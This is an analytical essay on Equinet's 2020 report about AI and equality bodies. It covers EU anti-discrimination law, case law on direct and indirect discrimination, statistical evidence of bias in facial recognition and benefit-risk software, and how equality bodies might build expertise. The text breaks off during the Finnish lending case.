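# Equinet's 2020 report "Regulating for an Equal AI: A New Role for Equality Bodies"

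## The report, its authors and the law it applies

Equality bodies are public institutions that help victims of discrimination, monitor discrimination and promote equal treatment. EU law requires every member state to have one, and some have several. Croatia and Portugal each had three in 2020. France gives the task to its Defender of Rights, and Germany gives it to its Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. These bodies belong to Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, which is based in Brussels. Equinet had 49 members in 2020, including some from non-EU countries such as Norway and Serbia.

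In 2020 Equinet published *Regulating for an Equal AI*, a study of what artificial intelligence (AI) means for equality bodies. Allen and Masters (2020) argued that existing equality law covers decisions made by software, and that equality bodies need more expertise, money and legal power to enforce it there. They use "AI" broadly, to include both machine learning, where a program finds patterns in data, and automated rules that a programmer wrote by hand.

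### How the study came about

Equinet's board committed to the study in its 2019 work programme. It had noted that no European study existed on how automated decisions might help or harm equality, and it expected many members to have a limited grasp of the subject. On its launch page for *Regulating for an Equal AI*, Equinet dates the board's observation to 2018 and says more narrowly that there was no study from the perspective of equality bodies. The narrower version is accurate, because Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) had already examined the topic in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. That study included recommendations to equality bodies, but it was a literature review, which its author called a "quick scan", and nobody had asked the bodies what they knew or did.

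In the summer of 2019, Equinet commissioned the report from Robin Allen and Dee Masters, barristers at Cloisters chambers in London. They specialise in equality and human rights law and have argued cases before the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. In 2018 they founded the AI Law Consultancy. Allen was one of three independent advisers to a British review of bias in algorithms, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW, 2020).

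"Regulating for an Equal AI" began with an online survey, open from July to September 2019, which 30 organisations answered. Its authors met members in Paris, Brussels and Berlin that autumn, and questioned the equality bodies of Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands more closely. Desk research continued into early 2020. They relied heavily on AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, for information on how AI was used in each country, because they found almost no other central source, and they describe the result as a snapshot. Three of their four legal case studies come from the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020 while they were still at work.

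Equinet had wanted an internal training tool, but the plan changed during drafting because an equality body cannot deal with AI alone. The same kind of software is used in banking, consumer products and policing, each of which has its own regulator, and data scientists have the technical knowledge. The report is therefore also addressed to governments, the EU and the Council of Europe, and its 30 recommendations are grouped by reader. Its six chapters cover the technology and its uses, the law, a programme of action and a checklist. Equinet also issued two companion documents: a summary with a framework for action, and the *Good Practice Guide*, which David Coulter of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission first developed.

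Equinet also urged its members to use the report in their replies to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a consultation document published in February 2020 on the rules the Commission might propose. In a joint introduction, Allen, Masters and Tena Šimonović Einwalter, who chaired Equinet's board, describe the White Paper as concerned mainly with the "supply side", meaning developers, vendors and distributors. They wanted equal attention to the people whom AI decisions affect and to their means of redress. Part of their reasoning was that a legislator cannot tell what new law AI requires until someone has tested how well existing law applies to it. The consultation eventually led to the EU's AI Act of 2024.

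Helena Dalli, then European Commissioner for Equality, wrote the preface. She warned that AI could amplify human prejudice and create new categories of unjust exclusion, and promised to keep working towards proper mandates and resources for equality bodies. She cited a non-binding 2018 Commission recommendation as the standard for that support, and binding directives came only in 2024.

### What European equality law forbids

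In 2020 no European law dealt specifically with discriminatory AI, so Allen and Masters worked from general equality law, which is based on Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 19 allows the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, to legislate against discrimination, but does not itself forbid it. The six grounds it covers, which lawyers call protected characteristics, are age, disability, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and racial or ethnic origin. The Council must act unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent.

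The actual prohibitions are in directives, which each member state has to write into its own law. Four of them matter here.

| Directive | Protected characteristic | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services |
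| 2006/54 | Sex | Work |

Allen and Masters leave Directive 2004/113 out of their list, although their statement that EU law protects women and men in the provision of goods and services depends on it. The race directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, which matters for any software that sorts people by citizenship.

As the table shows, the protection is uneven. Suppose a bank's algorithm for scoring loan applicants gives low scores to members of an ethnic minority and to people over 65. A loan is a service, so the minority applicants can rely on Directive 2000/43. The older applicants cannot rely on Directive 2000/78, which covers only employment. They have a case only if their country's own law forbids age discrimination by banks. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to close this gap, but the Council had still not adopted it when Allen and Masters wrote the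 report.

Many countries go further than the EU requires, and the two lending cases that Allen and Masters report show the effect. In one, an equality ombudsman investigated a state-owned bank that had used an algorithm to calculate the credit risk of a customer over 60, and the bank changed its rules. In the other, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that a lender had discriminated by refusing credit because of the applicant's place of residence, gender, age and language. Of those four grounds, only gender clearly falls under an EU directive on services.

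The European Convention on Human Rights applies to Equinet's members outside the EU and supplements EU law for those inside it. Article 14 protects a wider range of characteristics than EU law, but a claimant can use it only where the facts also involve another Convention right, such as respect for private life. A later protocol removes that condition, though not every state has accepted it.

Within the areas they cover, the directives forbid direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, as when a recruitment program deducts points from women. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation using it cannot justify it. A claimant need not prove an intention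 to discriminate in either case. The harm also need not have happened yet. The race directive's definition, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), refers to a rule that "would put" people at a disadvantage, so an equality body can in principle object to a system because of its likely effects.

An example from Zuiderveen Borgesius shows how easily a neutral criterion can disadvantage some job applicants. A company wants software to pick out good applicants and defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer, live further from the workplace and depend on unreliable transport, the program will learn to mark them down without being given their ethnic origin, even where they do the job better than their colleagues.

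That company could still defend itself. The defence, objective justification, goes back to *Bilka*, a 1986 judgment of the Court of Justice about a German department store whose pension scheme excluded many part-time workers, most of them women. In the summary that Allen and Masters give, the organisation must clear three hurdles:

1. The measure serves a legitimate aim.
2. The measure is capable of achieving that aim.
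3. The measure is proportionate, which it is not if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim.

Punctuality is a plausible aim, at least for shift work. The company would then have to show that its program identifies punctual people, and a vendor's assurance would hardly be enough. Finally, it would have to explain why it could not, for example, offer flexible starting times or rank applicants on the quality of their work. Most disputes about algorithms are likely to be about these last two points, since almost any organisation can name a respectable aim.

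Direct discrimination, unlike indirect discrimination, has no general defence of objective justification. The directives allow only limited exceptions. The widest is for age at work, where a state may permit direct differences of treatment if they are objectively justified. It therefore matters a great deal in practice whether a court classes an algorithm's effect as direct or indirect.

Someone turned down by a computer faces a further problem because the organisation holds nearly all the evidence. The directives ease this problem by dividing the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination (a prima facie case). The organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate, which in a case of indirect discrimination it may do by proving that its practice was justified. An organisation that cannot explain its own software may lose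 at this stage.

### How large a gap is enough: Europe and the United States

Statistics are a common way to build a prima facie case of indirect discrimination, and on this point Allen and Masters warn equality bodies about American software. Much AI originates in the United States or depends on American capital. Developers there have worked to avoid discrimination, partly because they fear group lawsuits, but they have had American law in mind.

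That law comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 judgment in which the US Supreme Court accepted that a neutral hiring requirement can be unlawful because of its adverse impact. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

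If a hiring program selects 50% of the men who apply and 42% of the women, it passes, because 42 divided by 50 is 0.84, which is above 0.8.

Allen and Masters call this a rule of "statistical significance", which is not quite right, because the ratio takes no account of how many people applied. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap of eight percentage points less than once in a thousand times, but with 50 of each it often would. The program passes the four-fifths rule in both cases. The American agencies knew of this weakness, and under their guidelines a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. *Title VII and AI* (2023), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on hiring software, describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. With a ratio of 0.84, the agencies are therefore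 unlikely to act, but the employer could still be liable, so the contrast with Europe is somewhat smaller than Allen and Masters suggest.

*Regulating for an Equal AI* relies on *Seymour-Smith*, a case about two women who lost their jobs in Britain in 1991 after about fifteen months. A tribunal refused to hear their complaints of unfair dismissal because British law protected only employees with two years' service (Court of Justice, 1999). When the government introduced that requirement in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The ratio between those figures is 0.89, well above the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths test. The Court doubted that the figures for that one year showed a large enough difference. But it added that "a lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity over a long period" could also establish a prima facie case, and left the assessment to the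 British courts. A majority of the House of Lords, in *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), found the disparity between 1985 and 1991 sufficient, but the women lost because the government had justified the rule.

So the 42% and 50% in the hiring example can support a claim in Europe if the gap lasts. One round of recruitment would probably not show this, but an algorithm that an employer runs unchanged for several years might show it well, since it applies the same criteria every time and can leave a record of the results. European claimants do not always need figures, however. According to the preambles to the two directives of 2000, national rules may let a claimant establish indirect discrimination "by any means including on the basis of statistical evidence".

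The American side of the comparison has changed since 2020. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the rules on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them for employment, and it reached the same conclusion about the Uniform Guidelines. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, and workers can still sue for disparate impact. The EEOC nevertheless planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, but it had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the timetable. If the EEOC rescinds that part, American vendors may have less reason to measure disparate impact, and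 a European equality body that asks for a vendor's own bias tests may find that there are none.

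## How to test an AI system for unlawful discrimination

Chapter 6 of *Regulating for an Equal AI* is a nine-question checklist for equality bodies assessing an AI system. The questions cover direct discrimination first, then indirect discrimination and its defence, and finally transparency, data protection, the choice of defendant and the powers of other regulators. Readers can try the checklist on four case studies in Chapter 3.

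The test omits a question that should come first, which is whether equality law covers the characteristic in the field where the system is used. Two of the case studies concern policing and immigration, where it is doubtful that the EU directives apply. In the 2019 legal opinion behind the immigration case, Allen and Masters relied on Britain's Equality Act, which goes further than EU law.

### Direct discrimination and proxies

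A doctor who belonged to a British gym chain could not open the women's locker room with her swipe card because the gym's computer used titles to work out members' sex and classed every "Doctor" as male. Allen and Masters call this a classic case of direct sex discrimination, since a male doctor would have had no trouble. The gym had no defence and made amends without a lawsuit.

Classifying the gym case as direct discrimination is right, but the reasoning needs another step. The gym applied the same rule to every doctor, so the rule looks neutral and the discrimination indirect. It was direct because the rule could disadvantage only women. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dekker* (1990), where an employer refused to hire a pregnant applicant. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but only women can be refused a job because they are pregnant.

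The same problem arises with proxies, which are data that stand in for something else, as a postcode may for ethnic origin. Under the first question of the checklist, Allen and Masters count it as direct discrimination when machine learning uses a personal trait as a proxy for sex or race. That is too broad as a general statement, and the classification matters because direct discrimination has no general defence.

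The Court treats a criterion as direct discrimination if it is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave staff extra leave and a bonus when they married, which was direct discrimination because same-sex couples could not marry in France at the time. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra proof of identity from a customer born outside the EU. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. Proxies that a program picks up from data, such as a postcode or a gap in a CV, usually match the protected group only roughly, so they are closer to the country-of-birth criterion in *Jyske Finans*.

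Using an imperfect proxy can still be direct discrimination if someone chose it because of the protected characteristic. The Court said so in *CHEZ* (2015), about a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. Software has no motives, and it is unclear what a test should look for instead. *Algorithms, artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025), from Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, treats the connection between the treatment and the protected characteristic as a separate question, which seems wise.

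Scholars disagree about how far direct discrimination extends. Gerards and Xenidis (2021), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, expect courts to fall back on indirect discrimination, and warn that this would open many more practices to justification. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue against the general consensus that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, lists the uncertainty over proxies as one of two main obstacles for rejected job applicants, and looks to the case law on inextricable links for an answer.

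The argument for direct discrimination is strongest where a program has copied decisions that were directly discriminatory. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s from its past admissions decisions. Its staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. In less clear cases, an equality body should argue both direct and indirect discrimination and find out how closely the proxy matches the protected group.

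### Indirect discrimination: what the figures have to show

Facial recognition software compares a face with stored photographs. It may miss the right person or match the wrong one, and these false matches can lead police to stop innocent people. The best evidence on such errors in Allen and Masters' report comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2019 tests of many algorithms. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to over 100. They were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces.

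If a police force's software performs like this, it puts some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. Allen and Masters see no evidence that European systems are any better. That is a good reason to demand a test, but it doesn't prove that the force's software discriminates, because the institute did not find the problem in every algorithm.

Their better-known figures are from *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, not programs that recognise individuals. The 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women whom the worst program took for men. That would be good evidence against a gym that used such a program to sort its members by gender, but it is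 only grounds for suspicion against a police force that uses facial recognition.

British councils may use "risk-based verification" to check claims for housing support, with commercial software rating each claim as low, medium or high risk. A low-risk claimant may only have to prove their identity, while a high-risk one may face credit checks and a home visit. Allen and Masters cite an audit in which the software rated 33% of claims as high risk in three successive years, when 20% was expected. They describe this as a high degree of false positives.

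The figures cannot show false positives without the results of the checks, because a false positive is a flagged claim that turns out to be correct. The 20% is a planning figure. According to *Annex 2* (2020), a study of the scheme by the campaign group medConfidential, the model puts 55% of claims in the low-risk group, 25% in the medium and 20% in the high, and directs 75% of the checking at the high-risk group. In practice the high-risk share has been as low as 13%. A share of 33% means that more people than planned faced intrusive checks, which may or may not have been justified.

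The audit also included a random sample of ten high-risk claimants, all of whom were working women. Allen and Masters concede that this could be a coincidence, but think it should have caused concern. Whether it should depends on the share of women among all claimants, which they do not give. If the software ignores sex and 60% of claimants are women, the chance that ten random high-risk claimants are all women is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. If 90% are women, the chance is 35%. Similarly, one would need to know how many claimants work to judge whether it matters that all ten had jobs. An equality body should instead ask how many men and women claimed, and how many in each group the software rated high risk.

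medConfidential's study contains better leads, which concern age and disability. Harrow, a London council, found the highest risk ratings among older people who received no benefits from the Department for Work and Pensions. The council noted in its equality assessment that claims from supported housing, where many disabled people live, were normally rated medium or high risk. Harrow stopped using the software.

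The last case study is the British Settled Status scheme, which let EU citizens stay after Brexit. Applicants usually had to show five years' continuous residence, and the Home Office first ran an automated check of tax and benefit records. The check covered thirteen benefits, but not Child Benefit or Child Tax Credit. Women made up 87% of Child Benefit recipients in August 2018. The Coram Children's Legal Centre therefore argued that, among applicants who had five years' residence, the check was more likely to fail women than men, and Allen and Masters agree.

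This is plausible, but it is a prediction. The 87% figure covers everyone who received Child Benefit, most of whom had no need to apply. A mother with a steady job might pass on her tax records alone. The Home Office reported that 73% of applicants did not have to supply further evidence of residence, but it would help to know how many of the other 27% were women. This gap in the evidence does not necessarily defeat a claim, since likely effects can be enough. A failed check did not mean refusal either. Applicants could upload documents and a caseworker looked at the file, though the Home Office did not tell them why the check had failed.

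### The defence, and where ethics comes in

Once an equality body has shown a disadvantage, the organisation must satisfy the three-part test from *Bilka*. Allen and Masters apply this test most convincingly to Settled Status. The Home Office wanted to save time and paper and to reduce error, and adding Child Benefit records to the check would have helped with all three. The check already used data from the tax authority, which pays Child Benefit. In their 2019 article, Allen and Masters thought it merely "arguable" that the Home Office's defence would fail. In the Equinet report, they think it would almost certainly fail because the records were left out, although they acknowledge in a footnote that there may have been technical reasons for this.

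"Regulating for an Equal AI" expresses doubt that facial recognition achieves its aim at all. It cites research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex on trials by London's Metropolitan Police, in which 63.64% of verified matches were wrong. The two decimal places are misleading, because the figure represents only 14 of 22 people, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 43% and 80%. The 22 were also only the people whom officers managed to stop and identify. Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could assess, they could confirm eight as correct, or 19%.

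The software can be accurate even if a high share of its matches are wrong. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are wanted. If the software finds four of the five and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent people, it will produce four correct alerts and about ten false ones. About 70% of its alerts will be wrong, although it will have correctly ignored 99.9% of innocent passers-by. A court might still find this good enough for catching violent offenders. The 63.64% figure is also not broken down by sex or ethnicity, so it is not evidence of discrimination.

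Allen and Masters also argue that users of facial recognition can hardly justify a biased system when a better one is possible. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru, but wrongly say that the pair trained a system on more balanced faces and got much better results. Buolamwini and Gebru actually assembled photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries to measure the errors of existing programs. A follow-up audit does support the conclusion, however. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies in the original study had released new versions of their programs, and that errors for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

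The restrictions on ethnicity and health data in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give organisations a fairly weak reason for saying they cannot look for bias, as *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) shows. Sex and age are not among the specially protected types of data. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use data on ethnicity to correct bias under six conditions, including that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough and that the developers delete the data afterwards.

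Benefit claims now have something closer to a real false-positive figure. The Guardian found that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate, and that more than 200,000 people had been investigated needlessly, according to AMLP Forum's *DWP algorithm identifies 200,000 individuals for potential fraud and error*. The flags came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which has its own risk-scoring tool for the benefit (Counsel's *Good decision-making*), so they do not measure the councils' software. A one-in-three hit rate may also be much better than checking at random. Not all councils have followed Harrow. Open Council Network's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) records one that approved the method again for 2025/26.

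Allen and Masters' argument about the aim itself is more contestable. Drawing on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group the European Commission appointed, they predict that courts will very likely accept an AI system's aim as legitimate only insofar as it is meant to improve individual and collective well-being. Facial recognition that makes people safer might pass, while more mundane commercial uses might not.

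The case law suggests otherwise. In *Bilka* itself the Court asked whether the measure met a "real need" of the business. In *Achbita* (2017) it accepted a security company's wish to appear neutral to its customers. The guidelines are also vague and not binding. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that shared principles can hide deep disagreement and that AI developers lack proven methods for putting them into practice. A judge would have trouble deciding a case on the basis of such guidelines.

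Ethical principles are more likely to matter in the proportionality test, as Allen and Masters also expect. An organisation that ignored well-known advice to test its software will find it hard to prove that no less discriminatory option existed. The AI Act has since turned some of that advice into law. But Deman (2026) argues that the Act treats bias as a technical matter and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to existing equality law. On that view, a company that complies with the Act may still discriminate unlawfully.

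### When nobody can see inside the system

The most important argument in Chapter 3 is that opacity may help the claimant when an AI system is a black box, meaning that nobody can trace its reasons or its owner will not disclose them. Allen and Masters rely on *Danfoss* (1989), in which a Danish employer paid individual supplements that its staff could not understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. They suggest that an opaque algorithm could shift the burden of proof in the same way, and "very possibly" through its lack of transparency alone.

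*Danfoss* does not go that far. The burden shifted in that case because the system was opaque and because women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees. In their article on the opinion, Allen and Masters more carefully say that the burden should shift if there is "some evidence" of discrimination and a complete lack of transparency. Equality bodies should use this version. For the benefits software, they would first need the ratings for men and women, and could then rely on the council's failure to explain any difference.

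In *Meister* (2012), a software developer of Russian origin applied twice for a job in Germany that matched her qualifications. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could consider a refusal of all access, along with other facts, in deciding whether to presume discrimination. Such a refusal can therefore support a claim, though it may not be enough on its own.

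That leaves most individuals unable to meet the burden of proof, which is the second of Parviainen's two obstacles. As medConfidential observes of benefit claimants, bias is "only measurable at a systemic or system-wide level", and a claimant sees only one decision. An equality body that can collect many decisions is much better placed to measure it.

In *Bridges*, British judges considered a challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. Public authorities in Britain have a duty to consider the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2017 the police had assessed the risk of direct discrimination but not indirect discrimination. The High Court nevertheless dismissed the complaint in 2019, which it thought had "an air of unreality" because there was no firm evidence of biased results. Allen and Masters object that the evidence was missing because the system was opaque.

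The Court of Appeal largely took their side in August 2020. It held that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through an independent test, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but the police still had to meet their own duty. The ruling is useful because the court found a breach without finding that the software was biased. However, it rests on a British duty that binds public bodies, so claimants against private companies elsewhere cannot rely on it.

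The District Court of The Hague reached a comparable result on 5 February 2020, when it held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records such as those on income, education and employment to identify people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government said that SyRI was fairly simple and did not use machine learning, but refused to prove this because, it argued, disclosure would help people cheat. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it did find a risk of links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or immigrant backgrounds. The fact that nobody could check for such bias strengthened the court's conclusion.

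### What data protection law adds

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data where an organisation relies on the public interest or on its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent. The right does not depend on discrimination, although Allen and Masters describe it in their article as preventing automated decisions where discrimination is occurring. Article 22 can therefore help a claimant who cannot prove discrimination.

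In 2020 an organisation could try to escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having a human sign off on the computer's result. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank took the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

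The British benefits software would make an interesting test of Article 22. A council officer may raise a claim's risk rating but never lower it, and claimants cannot appeal, so medConfidential sees a prima facie breach. The rating certainly determines the checks a claim receives, but it is less clear that extra checks affect a person as significantly as a refusal does.

It was also unclear how much an organisation had to explain. Allen and Masters report the view of the European Data Protection Board, the EU's group of data protection authorities, that people should receive enough information to understand the reasons for a decision, but not necessarily the algorithm. They hoped that the Court would go further. The Court addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract at about €10 a month because of a credit agency's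 automated assessment. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. An agency that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court suggested that an explanation could include how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what an equality body wants to know, such as how the result would have differed with another address or age. But each explanation concerns only one person, so showing that a group is disadvantaged requires many of them.

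### Whom to pursue, and who else can act

Two of the nine questions concern who the defendant should be. Allen and Masters list the designer of the system, the supplier of its data, the company that put it on the market and the organisation that uses it, and leave the choice among them to national law. The organisation that uses the system is normally the safest choice, because equality law applies to employers and service providers. The gym was liable to its member regardless of who had written its software. *SCHUFA* shows why the supplier matters too. If the agency had won, the bank could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated, and the agency could have said that it had not made any decision.

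The rest of the checklist covers other laws that may apply, including those on harassment (for instance through software that "undresses" people in photographs), privacy, consumer protection, competition and product liability. A challenge under these laws can succeed even when nobody can prove discrimination, as when SyRI was struck down on privacy grounds. Other regulators can also act faster. In October 2019 the French data protection authority concluded that two secondary schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille, could not lawfully go ahead with a plan to control entry by facial recognition, because badges would do the job with less intrusion.

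## How an equality body should equip itself

An equality body that wants to test an AI system needs some idea of where to look and staff who understand software. When Allen and Masters surveyed Equinet's members in summer 2019, many doubted that they had either. Chapter 5 of their report sets out a programme for acquiring both.

### The 2019 survey

Equinet sent the survey to all its members, and 30 replied.

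| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Were considering AI's effect on equality | Over 70% |
| Had started to act, or were considering it | Over 60% |
| Knew of a debate in their national legislature on regulating AI | 70% |
| Knew of a public debate on discrimination by AI | 60% |
| Were actively considering work with other organisations in their country | About 50% |
| Were not defining best practice | 70% |
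| Did not know of the EU's projects on AI | 30% |
| Did not know of the Council of Europe's initiatives | Just under 20% |

Knowledge of data protection law was also patchy. Seven respondents knew nothing about their country's steps under the relevant parts of the GDPR, and twelve knew nothing about those under the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and prosecutors use personal data.

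These figures describe the organisations that replied and are a weak guide to the rest of the network. If each organisation is counted once, "over 70%" means at least 22 of the 30. Equinet had 49 members, so the share of all members considering AI could be anywhere from 45% to 84%, depending on the 19 that did not reply. Some organisations also answered more than once, so it is unclear whether the percentages are of organisations or of replies. And because some countries have several members, the 30 organisations may represent far fewer than 30 countries.

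Equality bodies with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer the survey. If so, the results overstate how much the network knew about AI, and Allen and Masters' worry about members' ignorance is, if anything, too mild. The same bias would weaken their more encouraging finding, that members were inclined to do more.

"Regulating for an Equal AI" also treats it as worrying that "only" 70% of the equality bodies surveyed knew of a debate about AI in their legislature. But some of the others may have known of no debate because there had been none. The report gives no breakdown by country, so readers cannot tell how many were unaware of a debate that had taken place.

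### Many algorithms, few complaints

Most respondents could not name specific uses of AI in their own country, though they had gathered from the media that it must be "out there". Yet Allen and Masters found algorithms in use in job centres, banks, schools and police forces across Europe, and the public hardly ever complained to equality bodies about them. Allen and Masters attributed the rarity of complaints to a lack of transparency, since people do not complain about an algorithm if they do not know it was used to assess them. Britain's equality body, the EHRC, made the same point in 2022 when it began to monitor how public bodies use AI.

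This is probably the main explanation. But people may have complained about a refused loan or a lost benefit when neither they nor the equality body realised that software was involved. The survey cannot distinguish the two. In either case, a body that waits for complaints will learn very little about AI.

Allen and Masters hope for a virtuous circle, in which equality bodies inform the public and the public then brings them cases. General publicity will achieve little if people cannot tell when an algorithm has affected them personally. France requires public authorities to tell people when they base an administrative decision on an algorithm, a requirement Allen and Masters single out as significant.

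### The programme, step by step

The report's first two recommendations to equality bodies are to designate a team that follows developments in AI and to consider employing data scientists. A staff data scientist can examine confidential evidence and remain available for later cases, but may be hard to justify in a small body that receives few complaints about AI. Borrowing expertise is cheaper. Britain's data protection authority took on a postdoctoral researcher, and Unia, one of Belgium's two equality bodies, works with a group of experts from Flemish universities. Equinet's members can also train together, as they did in 2021 according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*. But academics have their own research to pursue and may leave when the funding ends. A body that borrows experts also needs someone on staff who can ask them precise questions.

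Allen and Masters say the "first urgent step" is to find out where AI is in use. They offer two main methods, a public inquiry and a desk review of published information. In an inquiry, the equality body interviews companies and authorities or holds hearings. A desk review costs less, and an academic institute, a charity or another regulator can share the work, but little is published about AI in the private sector. An inquiry can go deeper, but if the equality body cannot compel answers, the companies with the most to hide may decline to take part.

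"Regulating for an Equal AI" also suggests that Equinet's members divide the work across Europe, with one studying recruitment software and another financial services. This would save money, since the same kinds of system turn up in many countries. Each body would still have to find out which banks or employers in its own country use them.

The next step is a gap analysis, a review of which harms existing law covers and where it needs reform. Allen and Masters would have each body ask, among other things:

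- whether the law protects every characteristic in goods and services as well as at work;
- whether it is clear who is liable when a user, a vendor and a data supplier all had a part in the result;
- whether courts may infer discrimination from opacity, on the lines of *Danfoss*;
- whether organisations should have to assess an algorithm's potential to discriminate, as Canada already requires of its government departments.

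Changing the scope of national equality law would help more people sooner than the far more ambitious ideas in "Regulating for an Equal AI", such as a new human rights protocol or specialist AI courts. For example, it would give an older loan applicant a claim that EU law does not provide.

States should carry out their own gap analysis and also pay for the equality body to do an independent one. The second analysis is worthwhile because governments are among the main users of the systems in question and have reason to find their own laws adequate.

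An equality body can issue guidance. Guides for employers, developers and the public are quick to produce, but organisations are free to ignore them. Allen and Masters therefore mention binding guidance and codes of practice, which usually need the government's cooperation. Training can be more effective if it is compulsory. Estate agents in Finland have to complete a section on discrimination to qualify, a requirement suggested by the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's office thought that a training or certification scheme for organisations using AI would be a good step.

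Test cases can settle questions that guidance cannot. An equality body may bring its own case, or support or fund another's. Cost is the main obstacle. According to slides from a conference of Britain's Discrimination Law Association (DLA), a multinational company may take every possible legal point to "price out" the other side, and the claimant may have to pay data scientists to analyse the software. A claimant who wins in an employment tribunal is not awarded costs, and one who loses in another court may have to pay both sides' costs. A defeat can also set a precedent that protects the practice the equality body wanted to stop. It makes sense to start with a system whose criteria are already known.

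Working with other regulators is cheaper, yet only about half the respondents were considering it. Allen and Masters name the authorities for data protection, consumer protection, employment, healthcare and financial services as possible partners. A data protection authority may be able to obtain an explanation of a system when the equality body cannot, and the equality body knows what counts as discrimination.

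The last part of the programme concerns the people who build AI. Equality bodies should help universities teach equality to future programmers, and should take part in setting technical standards, for instance at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Teaching will take years to show results, and European courses do not reach the American developers who write much of the software. Technical standards can influence those developers, but an equality body has to send someone with enough technical knowledge to be taken seriously in the meetings. A body with one specialist should probably leave this work until last.

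### What powers are worth: Finland and France

Two early cases show why an equality body's mandate, meaning its tasks and legal powers, matters. The Finnish lending case began in July 2015, when a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give a reason, then said it had relied on a statistical score from another firm. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year.

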